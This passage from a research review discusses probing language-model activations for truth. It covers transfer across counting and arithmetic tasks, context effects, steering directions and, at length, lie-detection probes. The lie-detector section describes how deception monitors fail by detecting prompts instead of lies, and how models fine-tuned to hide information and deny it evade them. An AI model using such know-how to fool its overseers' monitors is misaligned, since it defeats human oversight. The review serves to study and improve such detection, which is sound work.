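At layer 25, a probe trained on F0 works well on F1, F2 and F3, but much less well on F4 and F5. Training on a harder task doesn't fix this. A probe trained on F3 has an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4.

To find out what makes F4 hard, Poulis and colleagues shortened its lists to four and then three cities. The in-domain score is almost 1 with two cities, drops with three, and barely changes with longer lists, so the difficulty seems to come from having to count at all.

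Arithmetic shows the same pattern. A1's probe loses much of its accuracy on A2 and even more on A3, and a probe trained on A2 stays below 0.65 on A3. But A1's probe has an average AUROC of 0.96 on the statements about cities in F0, F1 and F2, so adding an operation hurts this probe more than changing the topic.

A simple geometric argument could explain why lists of three cities are so much harder than lists of two. Suppose the activations represent the number of French cities along one direction, but the model hasn't yet compared it with the number in the statement "Exactly 2 of these cities are in France." In a list of two cities, false statements have a count of zero or one, so a probe can separate them from true ones with a single cutoff. In a list of three, the count can also be three, so the true statements lie between two groups of false ones and no single cutoff can separate them.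 If false statements had counts of zero, one and three equally often, a probe that gave higher scores to higher counts would have an AUROC of 2/3.

The same argument would explain the failed transfer from F3 to F4. A probe trained on F3 could learn that more matching cities make a statement more likely to be true. On F4, it would then give its highest scores to statements with too many matches, and end up near 0.5 if the false statements are split about equally between too many and too few. This guess is easy to check by plotting the probe's scores against the actual number of matching cities.

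### Asking the model whether the statement is correct

All of these results come from bare statements. In another experiment, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activations at the final colon. They also tried questions that ask for "TRUE or FALSE", ask whether the model can evaluate the statement, or refer to arithmetic.

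The truth directions with and without the question are almost perpendicular for F0, F1 and F2, but for arithmetic and counting they become more similar in the last layers. The directions for differently worded questions are close to each other throughout.

Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to activations from prompts that included the question. The arithmetic probes got somewhat worse. The F0 and F1 probes dropped sharply at particular layers, and those for F3 to F5 lost a lot of accuracy throughout. Nearly perpendicular directions can still produce similar scores, as Ying and colleagues show with their weighted cosine, which may explain why the F0 and F1 probes failed only at some layers.

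However, retraining the probes with the question in the prompt improves transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, the average AUROC on F0 to F2 rises from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on A1. For probes trained on A2, it rises from a weak score to 0.96. The question that refers only to arithmetic helps less.

Adding a question changes several things at once, so Poulis and colleagues tested prompts that contain only some of the additions.

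| Before the statement | After it | Direction compared with the bare statement | Transfer from arithmetic to facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | Closely aligned | – |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Different in most layers | Like the bare statement |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Different in most layers | Like the bare statement |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Most different; nearly perpendicular for F0 to F2 | Improved |

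*The control prompts and the original question.*

Replacing the final colon with a period had little effect, so the difference in punctuation can't explain the result. The nonsense sentence and the instruction to read show that extra words and an answer cue turn the direction somewhat but don't improve transfer. The question without "Answer:" barely turns the direction. The full effect therefore needs both a question about correctness and a place where the model is about to answer it.

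The vector over "Answer:" may encode the model's upcoming reply. If so, a probe trained on sums should work on statements about cities, and vice versa, because correct examples of both call for the same reply. The vector would have to encode something more general than a particular word, since questions that call for "TRUE" and for "yes" give similar directions. A probe on a bare statement would instead detect whatever the model computes while reading it.

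Asking "Is the following correct?" delays the point at which F3 becomes readable and lowers the scores for F4 and F5. With this question, A3's probe scores only 0.59 in-domain at layer 25. The question therefore doesn't reveal a hidden ability to judge the hard tasks. If the model could easily count the cities but usually didn't do so, asking about correctness should have helped.

### The other Llama and Gemma models

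Poulis and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. In all three models, transfer among F0, F1 and F2 was strong, but transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low regardless of the prompt.

In the Llama models, asking about correctness mainly improved transfer from arithmetic to the simple facts F0, F1 and F2. In the Gemma models, it most clearly improved transfer from the counting tasks F3–F5 to the same facts. Both results fit the idea that the question makes the model produce a verdict in a common format, but a prompt that helps one kind of probe in Llama may do little for it in Gemma.

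Four models of these sizes are a narrow sample. None is a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, and larger models may be able to count or calculate more in a single pass.

### Context changes the verdict too

Schouten and colleagues studied what happens when a premise comes before the hypothesis being probed. In one example, the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December follows a premise about whether December falls in the winter there. A relevant premise should change the probability that the probe assigns to the hypothesis, but an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters should not.

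Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on science questions without premises and read it at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The average probability it assigned to a hypothesis was 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one, so the probe responds to premises even though it was trained without them. But it also responds to context that it should ignore. Random characters changed the probability 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise 0.90 times as much. When the training data included premises, the best probe, at layer 18, reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

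No layer tested gave a probe that was accurate but unaffected by the premises, so an experimenter can't isolate how the model represents a statement's truth on its own by reading an earlier layer. The most accurate layer also wasn't always the most consistent. For logistic regression trained with premises, accuracy was highest at layer 18, at 96 percent, but overall consistency errors were lowest at layer 14, where accuracy was 95 percent. Someone who cares about consistency might reasonably choose layer 14.

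A premise's position along the truth direction has some influence on the hypothesis. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the vectors of affirmed premises toward "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, the probability of the hypotheses that followed from them fell by at most about ten percentage points. Context therefore affects the probe at least partly through how the model represents the premise.

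Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction. They told four instruction-tuned models to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant text such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for the false reply from those for the true one, then compared the resulting vectors with and without the text. The two vectors never coincided, but how close they came varied by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, they were nearly perpendicular in early layers, started to converge around layer 9, and were closest near layer 15. In two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, they were closest at layers 20 to 25.

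Irrelevant text also had a large effect here. At the final layer of the Llama model, fact-checks about geography turned the vector only 2.8 degrees more than random characters did, while texts that contradicted what the model had learned turned it 22 degrees more.

These angles are weaker evidence about truth than they seem, because they don't depend on which reply is true. Swapping the true and false labels on every reply would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angle may mostly describe how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, which for any single statement is also a contrast between true and false. Adarsh and colleagues also trained probes on the true and false labels, and these often did best in the middle layers, consistent with other work on simple facts.

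### Why the hard tasks separate so poorly

The simplest explanation is that the models can't do the harder tasks. To judge "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13", a model has to compute 52 and 4 without writing them down and keep them available for a later layer, and it may run out of layers. Poulis and colleagues argue that inability can't explain the failed transfer from F3 to F4, because F4's own probe works reasonably well. That is fair, but with a score of 0.82, the model could still get many statements wrong. They didn't analyze the models' answers. Comparing the probe with the model's yes or no answers on the same statements would show how much of the weakness comes from the model.

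The model might also represent the truth of these statements in a form that a linear probe can't read. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but used only linear probes. The geometric argument about counting is one example. If it is right, a small neural network trained on F4 should clearly beat logistic regression, because it could learn to accept a middle range of counts and reject both ends. The experiments also read only the last token. Partial results, such as a running count of the city names, could be stored at earlier tokens and reach the last one incompletely or not at all.

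Statement length doesn't explain the results very well, even though the harder tasks are longer by design. Going from two cities to three adds only one name but causes most of the drop, while adding two more names changes little. The expressions in A3 are also much shorter than the compound sentences in F2, on which probes are almost perfect.

Long sums and lists of cities may also just look unusual to a model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied this by making familiar statements look strange while trying to preserve the facts in them. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the results were by their perplexity, which is

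perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the tokens higher probabilities.

This test trained new probes on each altered version, unlike most tests of transfer, so a low score suggests that the true and false activations have themselves become harder to tell apart. On the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Scores fell as perplexity rose, with similar slopes for linear probes (−0.43) and small neural networks (−0.46). The model's own answers to a true-or-false question got worse faster, with a slope of −0.64.

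For reworded statements, a non-linear probe doesn't recover what a linear one loses, and the model's answers get worse too. Filtering for facts the model knows didn't help either. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, scores fell about as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly before they were changed as for the full set. Some of the changes may still have damaged the content, since a badly misspelled name can make a fact unrecognizable to anyone.

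Perplexity doesn't fully explain the results even in these experiments. Translation barely changed perplexity, but hurt the neural-network probe more than the increase would predict. Negation affected neither perplexity nor this probe's score. Bürger and colleagues' equation implies the negation result, because a probe trained on negated statements can use the direction that separates true ones from false ones and doesn't have to transfer from affirmative statements.

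Haller and colleagues tested ten models from four families and found some decline almost everywhere. They report the steepest decline for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (slope −1.53), and the mildest for Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). I would not read much into the size of that gap.

The paper calls its slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with a single predictor can't fall below −1, so the scale of the reported slopes is unclear. The paper also reports each probe only at its best layer, so we can't tell whether unusual wording moves the best layer or weakens the separation at every depth.

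Unusual wording may contribute to the low scores for A2 and A3, because expressions with several operations and brackets are probably rarer in training data than simple sums. It is a much less convincing explanation for counting, because the probe's score has already dropped for lists of three cities, which read almost exactly like lists of two.

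## Lie detectors, where the training data can pick the wrong layer

Most of the probes so far classify statements that researchers supplied, so a label only had to record whether the statement was true. A lie detector classifies the model's own answers. Lying usually means stating something one believes to be false, so the label also depends on what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant.

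To get enough lies, researchers usually tell the model to lie or give it a role that calls for lying. Honest answers and lies then follow different instructions, so a probe can get every label right by detecting the instruction. The layer where it does this best may have nothing to do with lying.

### How an early layer can look perfect

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a widely used probe of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then insert the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as its reply in both cases, and train logistic regression to predict which instruction the model was given.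 They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe never reads the words that make the statement true or false. The probe is meant to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the text is true.

Since the replies are identical, the classes differ only in the instruction. Attention can copy information from the word "deceptive" to later tokens within a few layers, probably before the model has computed what a deceptive person would say about whales.

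A small calculation shows why a validation score can miss this. Suppose honest answers and lies differ along two perpendicular coordinates, with bell-shaped scores of equal spread. One coordinate reflects the instruction and separates the classes by 8 times that spread at both layers 4 and 20. The other reflects the falsity of the answer and separates them by 0 at layer 4 and by 2 times the spread at layer 20.

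| Test of the mean-difference probe | AUROC at layer 4 | AUROC at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data with the two instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Honest answers and lies after the same instruction | 0.50 | 0.63 |

*A worked example with invented numbers.*

The validation score gives no reason to prefer layer 20, and it doesn't show how poor the probe there is. A probe that used only the second coordinate at that layer would reach 0.92, but this one puts most of its weight on the instruction.

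### Layer 4 or layer 22 in Llama 3.3 70B

Von Klinski and colleagues compared existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, numbered here from 0. For each probe, they held out part of the training data and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on it. Most of the chosen layers were between 18 and 34, or roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model. For two probes, however, the rule gave layers 4 and 5:

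- The instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got layer 4.
- Their self-description probe got layer 5. It asks "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracts the activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes".

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose the layers for these two probes on a separate dataset, in which the model plays characters who have a reason to deceive or to tell the truth. They selected layers 22 and 36. They say the change gives the two probes an advantage and is consistent with how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally chose their layers.

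The main test uses 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, the researchers collected a false answer from the persona and a true one from the ordinary assistant. In one version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. In the other, both answers follow the persona's prompt, so a detector can't use the prompt to tell which one is false.

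Three further tests reverse a possible shortcut:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes the false answer but may say either.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for a number in square brackets, and the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]". The true answer breaks the instruction and the false one follows it.

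| Test | Instruction pair, layer 4 | Instruction pair, layer 22 | Self-description, layer 5 | Self-description, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, separate prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Personas, same prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Persona belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Compliance | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

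*AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones, from von Klinski and colleagues.*

The instruction-pair probe does clearly better at layer 22 than at layer 4 when each answer keeps its own prompt, but slightly worse when both answers share a prompt. At layer 4, the probe is close to chance on most tests, so what it learned barely generalizes beyond its training data. What it learned at layer 22 does generalize, but the compliance score of 0.170 suggests that it reflects whether the model is following instructions more than whether the answer is true.

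The role-play data may have favored such a layer. Its scenarios don't repeat the training instruction, so a layer that encodes only the wording of that instruction should do badly on them. But each scenario still indicates whether the character has a reason to lie, so a probe can do well by using the context instead of the answer.

The self-description probe is strongly inverted at layer 36, most completely on the persona-belief test. Flipping its sign would raise the score on that test to 1.000 and the score with separate prompts to 0.804, but it would lower the compliance score to 0.044, so neither sign works on all five tests. A single pair of answers defines a direction, but other data is needed to determine which end means "lie". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already used their own results to give this probe the opposite sign from the one its question suggests.

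The training data doesn't fully determine the chosen layer. Another tested probe uses nearly the same instruction pairs but finds its direction by principal component analysis, and the same rule selected layer 34 for it. In early layers, the instruction's signal may be strong enough for logistic regression to find but too weak for principal component analysis.

### A middle layer can have the same problem

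| What the probe learned from | Layer | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 18 | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 20 | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Characters with or without a reason to lie | 21 | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 31 | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
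| Instruction pairs, principal components | 34 | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 34 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements in chat format plus forced-opposite questions | 20 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

*AUROC of seven probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each at the layer that the validation rule gave, from von Klinski and colleagues.*

The probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" reads layer 31, a depth at which many truth probes work well. Its AUROC still falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers follow the persona's prompt, though it rises to 0.991 when both follow the ordinary assistant's prompt. The probe is therefore almost perfect when the expected answer is true, but tends to rank answers backwards when the prompt calls for a false one.

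The last row of the table shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid this. Its training data includes forced-opposite questions, such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after an instruction to always answer "No". They insert both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest, so here the honest answer goes against the instruction and is improbable.

The validation rule selected layer 20 for both this probe and the older one trained on statements in chat format, so the gain in compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 comes from the training data rather than a better layer. That gain is unsurprising, since the researchers built the training data to defeat that shortcut. The improvement on the personas, from 0.885 to 0.976 with a shared prompt, is better evidence because none of the training examples involve personas.

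The older probe's results also carry over poorly between models. With a shared persona prompt, its AUROC is 0.885 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.668 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.215 on Gemma 4 31B. The new probe's scores on the three models are 0.976, 0.900 and 0.988.

### Nearly flat curves in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes at every layer of four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of each reply.

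In all four models, the AUROC was above 0.98 within the first 15 to 20 percent of the layers. Beyond 30 percent depth, it stayed above 0.996 through the final layer. Kumar worried that the early layers might encode only the system prompt, so he excluded the first 30 percent when choosing the best layer.

| Model | Layers | Best layer after the exclusion | Depth fraction | Peak over all layers (95% interval) |
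|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 8 | 0.31 | 13 (7–25) |
| 4B | 34 | 33 | 0.97 | 6 (1–32) |
| 12B | 48 | 23 | 0.48 | 31 (18–47) |
| 27B | 62 | 27 | 0.44 | 26 (9–61) |

*Best layers for the instruction data in Gemma 3, from Kumar. The last column comes from repeated resampling of the data.*

These "best" layers mean very little. In the 1B model, the chosen layer is the first one not excluded, and in the 4B model it is at the far end of the network. The differences are so small that the layer that scores highest could easily be due to chance.

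A curve might be flat because the model computes the relevant distinction early and carries it forward, or because the dataset contains an easy shortcut that can be detected at every layer. A sweep on held-out data from the same dataset looks the same in both cases.

The models in Kumar's study often failed to lie, which makes it possible to check whether the probe detects false answers. Between 29 and 41 percent of the replies labeled "deceptive" contained the correct answer. A probe for false answers should be unable to separate these from honest replies, giving an AUROC near 0.5. Instead, the AUROC was 0.999 in the 4B model and 0.998 in the 27B model, about the same as for replies without the correct answer. Kumar acknowledges that the probe may detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but thinks it more likely that the probe just recognizes the prompt.

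The check for correct answers only looked for an exact string, so a reply saying "World War II" counted as a lie because the answer key said "WWII". This mislabeled some true replies as lies, but it doesn't explain the near-perfect scores on replies that did contain the correct answer.

Excluding early layers didn't solve the problem either. The probes in this check read layer 33 of the 4B model and layer 27 of the 27B model, both well beyond the cutoff. The exclusion prevents an experimenter from choosing layer 4, but later layers can still carry information about the instruction, so a probe there can still detect the prompt instead of lying.

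Obvious differences in vocabulary can't account for the probe's success, because a simple classifier given only the words of the replies had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.56.

On other datasets, probe accuracy varies by layer. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments generated by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was near 50 percent in early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly toward the end. This makes a shortcut in the first few layers unlikely, though a probe could still be using a subtler one in the layers where accuracy peaks.

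The effect of model size also differs between the two datasets. Boxo and colleagues found accuracy near chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 70 to 80 percent above 7 billion, with over 90 percent for versions trained to reason. Kumar's probe already has an AUROC of 0.999 in the 1B model. If a probe can get the labels right from the instruction alone, even a very small model can appear to have an excellent representation of lying.

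### How much the choice of layer matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, tokens and layers. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of layer explained 2.7 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 5.8 percent.

The choice of layer can still matter. The Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all in the middle or later part of the model. In Llama 3.3 70B, von Klinski and colleagues found that the instruction-pair probe's AUROC differed by 0.22 between layers 4 and 22 on the personas with separate prompts. The small share for layer choice in Gemma is evidence that, once the early layers are excluded, better training data is likely to help more than refining the choice of layer.

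Kumar tested more directly whether choosing a better layer could fix failed transfer. He used three kinds of deception: following an instruction to lie, playing a deceptive character, and contradicting a belief the model had stated elsewhere. In the 27B model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. Retraining each probe at the target dataset's best layer lowered the average transfer AUROC from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the 27B model.

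The starting averages are uncertain, because the paper's full transfer results average about 0.58 and 0.42 for what should be the same probes. The flat curves also weaken the test. The "best" layer for the target dataset is the one with the highest score on that dataset alone, and that choice may be almost arbitrary if many layers score near 1. An experimenter would have to plot the transfer score at every layer to find out whether any layer supports transfer.

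The choice of layer can matter more when a detector needs a fixed cutoff. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the cutoff so that their probe would flag 1 percent of ordinary assistant replies, then reported the share of lies that scored above it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this procedure unstable, because small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large changes in the share of lies caught.

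The instability is easy to reproduce with bell curves of equal width, assuming ordinary replies score like honest ones:

| Separation of the classes, in units of their spread | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |

*A worked example of how a small change in AUROC can hide a large change in detection.*

Two neighboring layers could differ this much and still look equivalent in a plot of AUROC. The method of calculating the cutoff can matter about as much. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the earlier work on a role-play dataset, they found that the released code set the cutoff from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector averages scores over a whole reply. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught from 96 to 73.2 percent.

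### Lie detection across models

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 31 open models with about 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They chose the layer and type of probe separately for each model, using validation data with different questions and prompts from the test data. Differences between models are therefore less likely to come from a badly chosen fixed layer.

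For all four detectors, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged) rose with a model's score on a general capability index. The rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71. Two of the detectors were linear or small neural-network probes on activations from one layer.

| Model | Capability index | Instruction-pair probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
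|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

*Balanced accuracy on prompted lies for some of the models that Cooney and colleagues tested.*

Probe performance tends to rise with a model's capability rather than its parameter count. Both probes do better on Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B or the much larger Llama model. But there are large exceptions. Kimi K2.6 has the highest capability score but fairly ordinary results, and Gemma 4 31B is among the best models for one probe and among the worst for the other.

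The trend may partly reflect how clearly a model represents its instructions, because these lies also come from prompts that tell the model to lie or give it a role that calls for lying. Validating on new prompts protects against a probe that has learned particular wording, but not against one that detects a general instruction to be dishonest.

Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something without being told to in the prompt. For example, some assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instruction-pair probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Both probes' AUROCs fell less, to 0.75, so badly placed cutoffs explain part of the drop in accuracy.

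They trained new probes for each of these models but chose the layers using validation data from prompted lies. Another layer might work better for lies that come from training. This can't fully explain the instruction-pair probe's failure, because it also failed when a prompt produced the hidden-gender behavior, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 in that case, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later failure. Testing probes at every layer of the fine-tuned models would show whether the information had moved to another layer or become harder to read at all of them.

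### Choosing a layer where the shortcut fails

A validation set can only help to choose a layer if a probe that uses the suspected shortcut would score badly on it. For a probe trained with honest and dishonest instructions, the set could put true and false answers after the same instruction, or put true answers after the dishonest instruction and false answers after the honest one. A probe that detects only the instruction would score near 0.5 in the first case and could fall toward 0 in the second. Validation sets for truth probes likewise need negated statements, because a probe can look perfect on affirmative statements at a layer where it ranks false negated statements above true ones.

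Some of this data should also go into training. If the probe has learned only the shortcut, testing it at other layers may only find the layer where the shortcut does the least harm. Von Klinski and colleagues included forced-opposite questions in both the training and the validation data, and their simple rule then led to a layer that worked well. The final test still needs separate data, preferably with a different kind of lie.

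This method only covers shortcuts that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the likelihood, persona-belief and compliance tests, so anyone choosing a layer by those tests would have accepted it. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

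## The layer and direction that change a model's answers

Even a probe that passes all such tests doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction when it answers. Marks and Tegmark tested this in LLaMA-2 by steering, or adding a direction to the model's activations to change its output. Their experiments and later ones suggest that the best direction for classifying statements as true or false is usually not the best one for steering. The choice of layer also seems to matter much more for steering than for classification.

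### Making LLaMA-2 call a false statement true

The prompt shows the model two labeled Spanish translations, one false and one true, then a third that the model has to label by completing "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark add a truth direction to the vectors over the third translation's last word and period if the translation is false, and subtract it if the translation is true. They do this at all the layers that activation patching had identified for those positions. None of the directions come from Spanish statements, so the test also measures how well they transfer to such statements.

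They score the result by the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a group of statements. For false statements,

NIE = (D(false, steered) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and steering raises the first value to −0.08, the NIE is 0.52/1.3, or 0.4. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements, the two groups swap places in the formula.

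| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mean difference | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
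| Larger than | Mean difference | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Mean difference | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely text | Mean difference | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

*NIEs of directions added to LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, from Marks and Tegmark.*

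In the 13B model, the logistic regression direction trained on cities has normalized indirect effects (NIEs) of only .13 and .19, compared with .77 and .90 for the mean-difference direction. Yet the two kinds of probe classify the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy. In the 70B model, the two methods have much closer NIEs.

Even within one method, a direction that classifies better can steer worse. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data makes the probes more accurate on Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it cuts the mean difference's NIE on false statements from .71 to .26. The mean difference from the "likely" dataset reaches an NIE of .70, even though it is a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it may work because true Spanish statements are also much more probable than false ones. A high NIE therefore shows that a direction can change the model's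 answer, but the direction may represent something other than truth.

### How hard each direction pushes

Part of the gap in the 13B model may come from scaling. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. With w as the probe's weights and d as the mean difference, the added vector is

θ = (w · d / ‖w‖²) w

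where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For the mean-difference probe, w equals d, so θ is just d. For any other probe, θ is shorter than d by a factor equal to the cosine between w and d, and it also points in a different direction. It therefore moves the activations along d only cos² as far.

With a cosine of 0.42, this would be 18 percent of the distance. If the verdict depended only on movement along d, the logistic regression direction would have 18 percent of the mean difference's effect. The measured ratios for cities are .13/.77, or 17 percent, and .19/.90, or 21 percent. I chose the cosine to fit these ratios, but measurements in newer models show that it is realistic for a good probe.

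A larger multiple of the logistic regression direction might change the model's answers as much as the other direction does, but it would also disturb the rest of the model's output more. A fair comparison has to keep that disturbance equal for both directions.

### Between the best probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. For each, they computed a family of directions:

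w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the experimenter varies. A very large λ gives the direction of the mean difference. A small λ corrects for the spread within each class and, given enough data, gives the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no direction separates them better than the Fisher discriminant.

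A two-coordinate example shows how much the best direction for probing can differ from the best one for steering. Suppose the mean difference between true and false statements is d = (3, 1), and the variances within each class are 9 and 0.25. As a probe, d has an AUROC of only 0.78 because it relies heavily on the noisy first coordinate. The discriminant, (1/3, 4), has an AUROC of 0.94. But the two directions are 67 degrees apart, and adding the discriminant barely changes the first coordinate, where true and false statements differ most on average. If the model uses that coordinate to choose its answer, the discriminant will steer it less effectively than d, despite being the better probe.

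Sadeghi and Becker measure steering's effect on truthfulness by the answer margin, the log-likelihood of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. They measure the side effect by comparing the model's next-word predictions for 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without steering, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They steer at six strengths and interpolate to find each direction's effect on truthfulness at the same size of side effect.

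At about 44 percent of the models' depth, the best truthfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97 and lay near the direction obtained when λ equals the average within-class variance per coordinate. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference. When their side effects were equal, steering along the direction at that λ changed the answer margin 21 percent as much as steering along the mean difference in Llama, 25 percent as much in Qwen and 64 percent as much in Gemma.

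In Gemma, the mean difference barely works as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596. Steering along it still increased the answer margin by 0.56, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the most likely wrong answer by about 1.75. This may not change the model's answer, and Sadeghi and Becker don't report how often it did.

The cosines explain most of this pattern. At the probe end of the family, the cosine with the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, and with the side effect held fixed, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. A prediction based only on these two numbers correctly identified which part of the family contained the best steering directions for all six combinations of model and concept, but it underestimated the effects in Gemma.

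The mean difference isn't always the best direction for steering. In a control experiment, Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompts to match the texts used for probing. The best directions for steering were still closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were. But in Gemma, the mean difference's effect on truthfulness fell to 0.19, and the direction near the best probe now steered 1.3 times as strongly. Sadeghi and Becker also computed and tested the truthfulness directions on one dataset, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to other kinds of statements.

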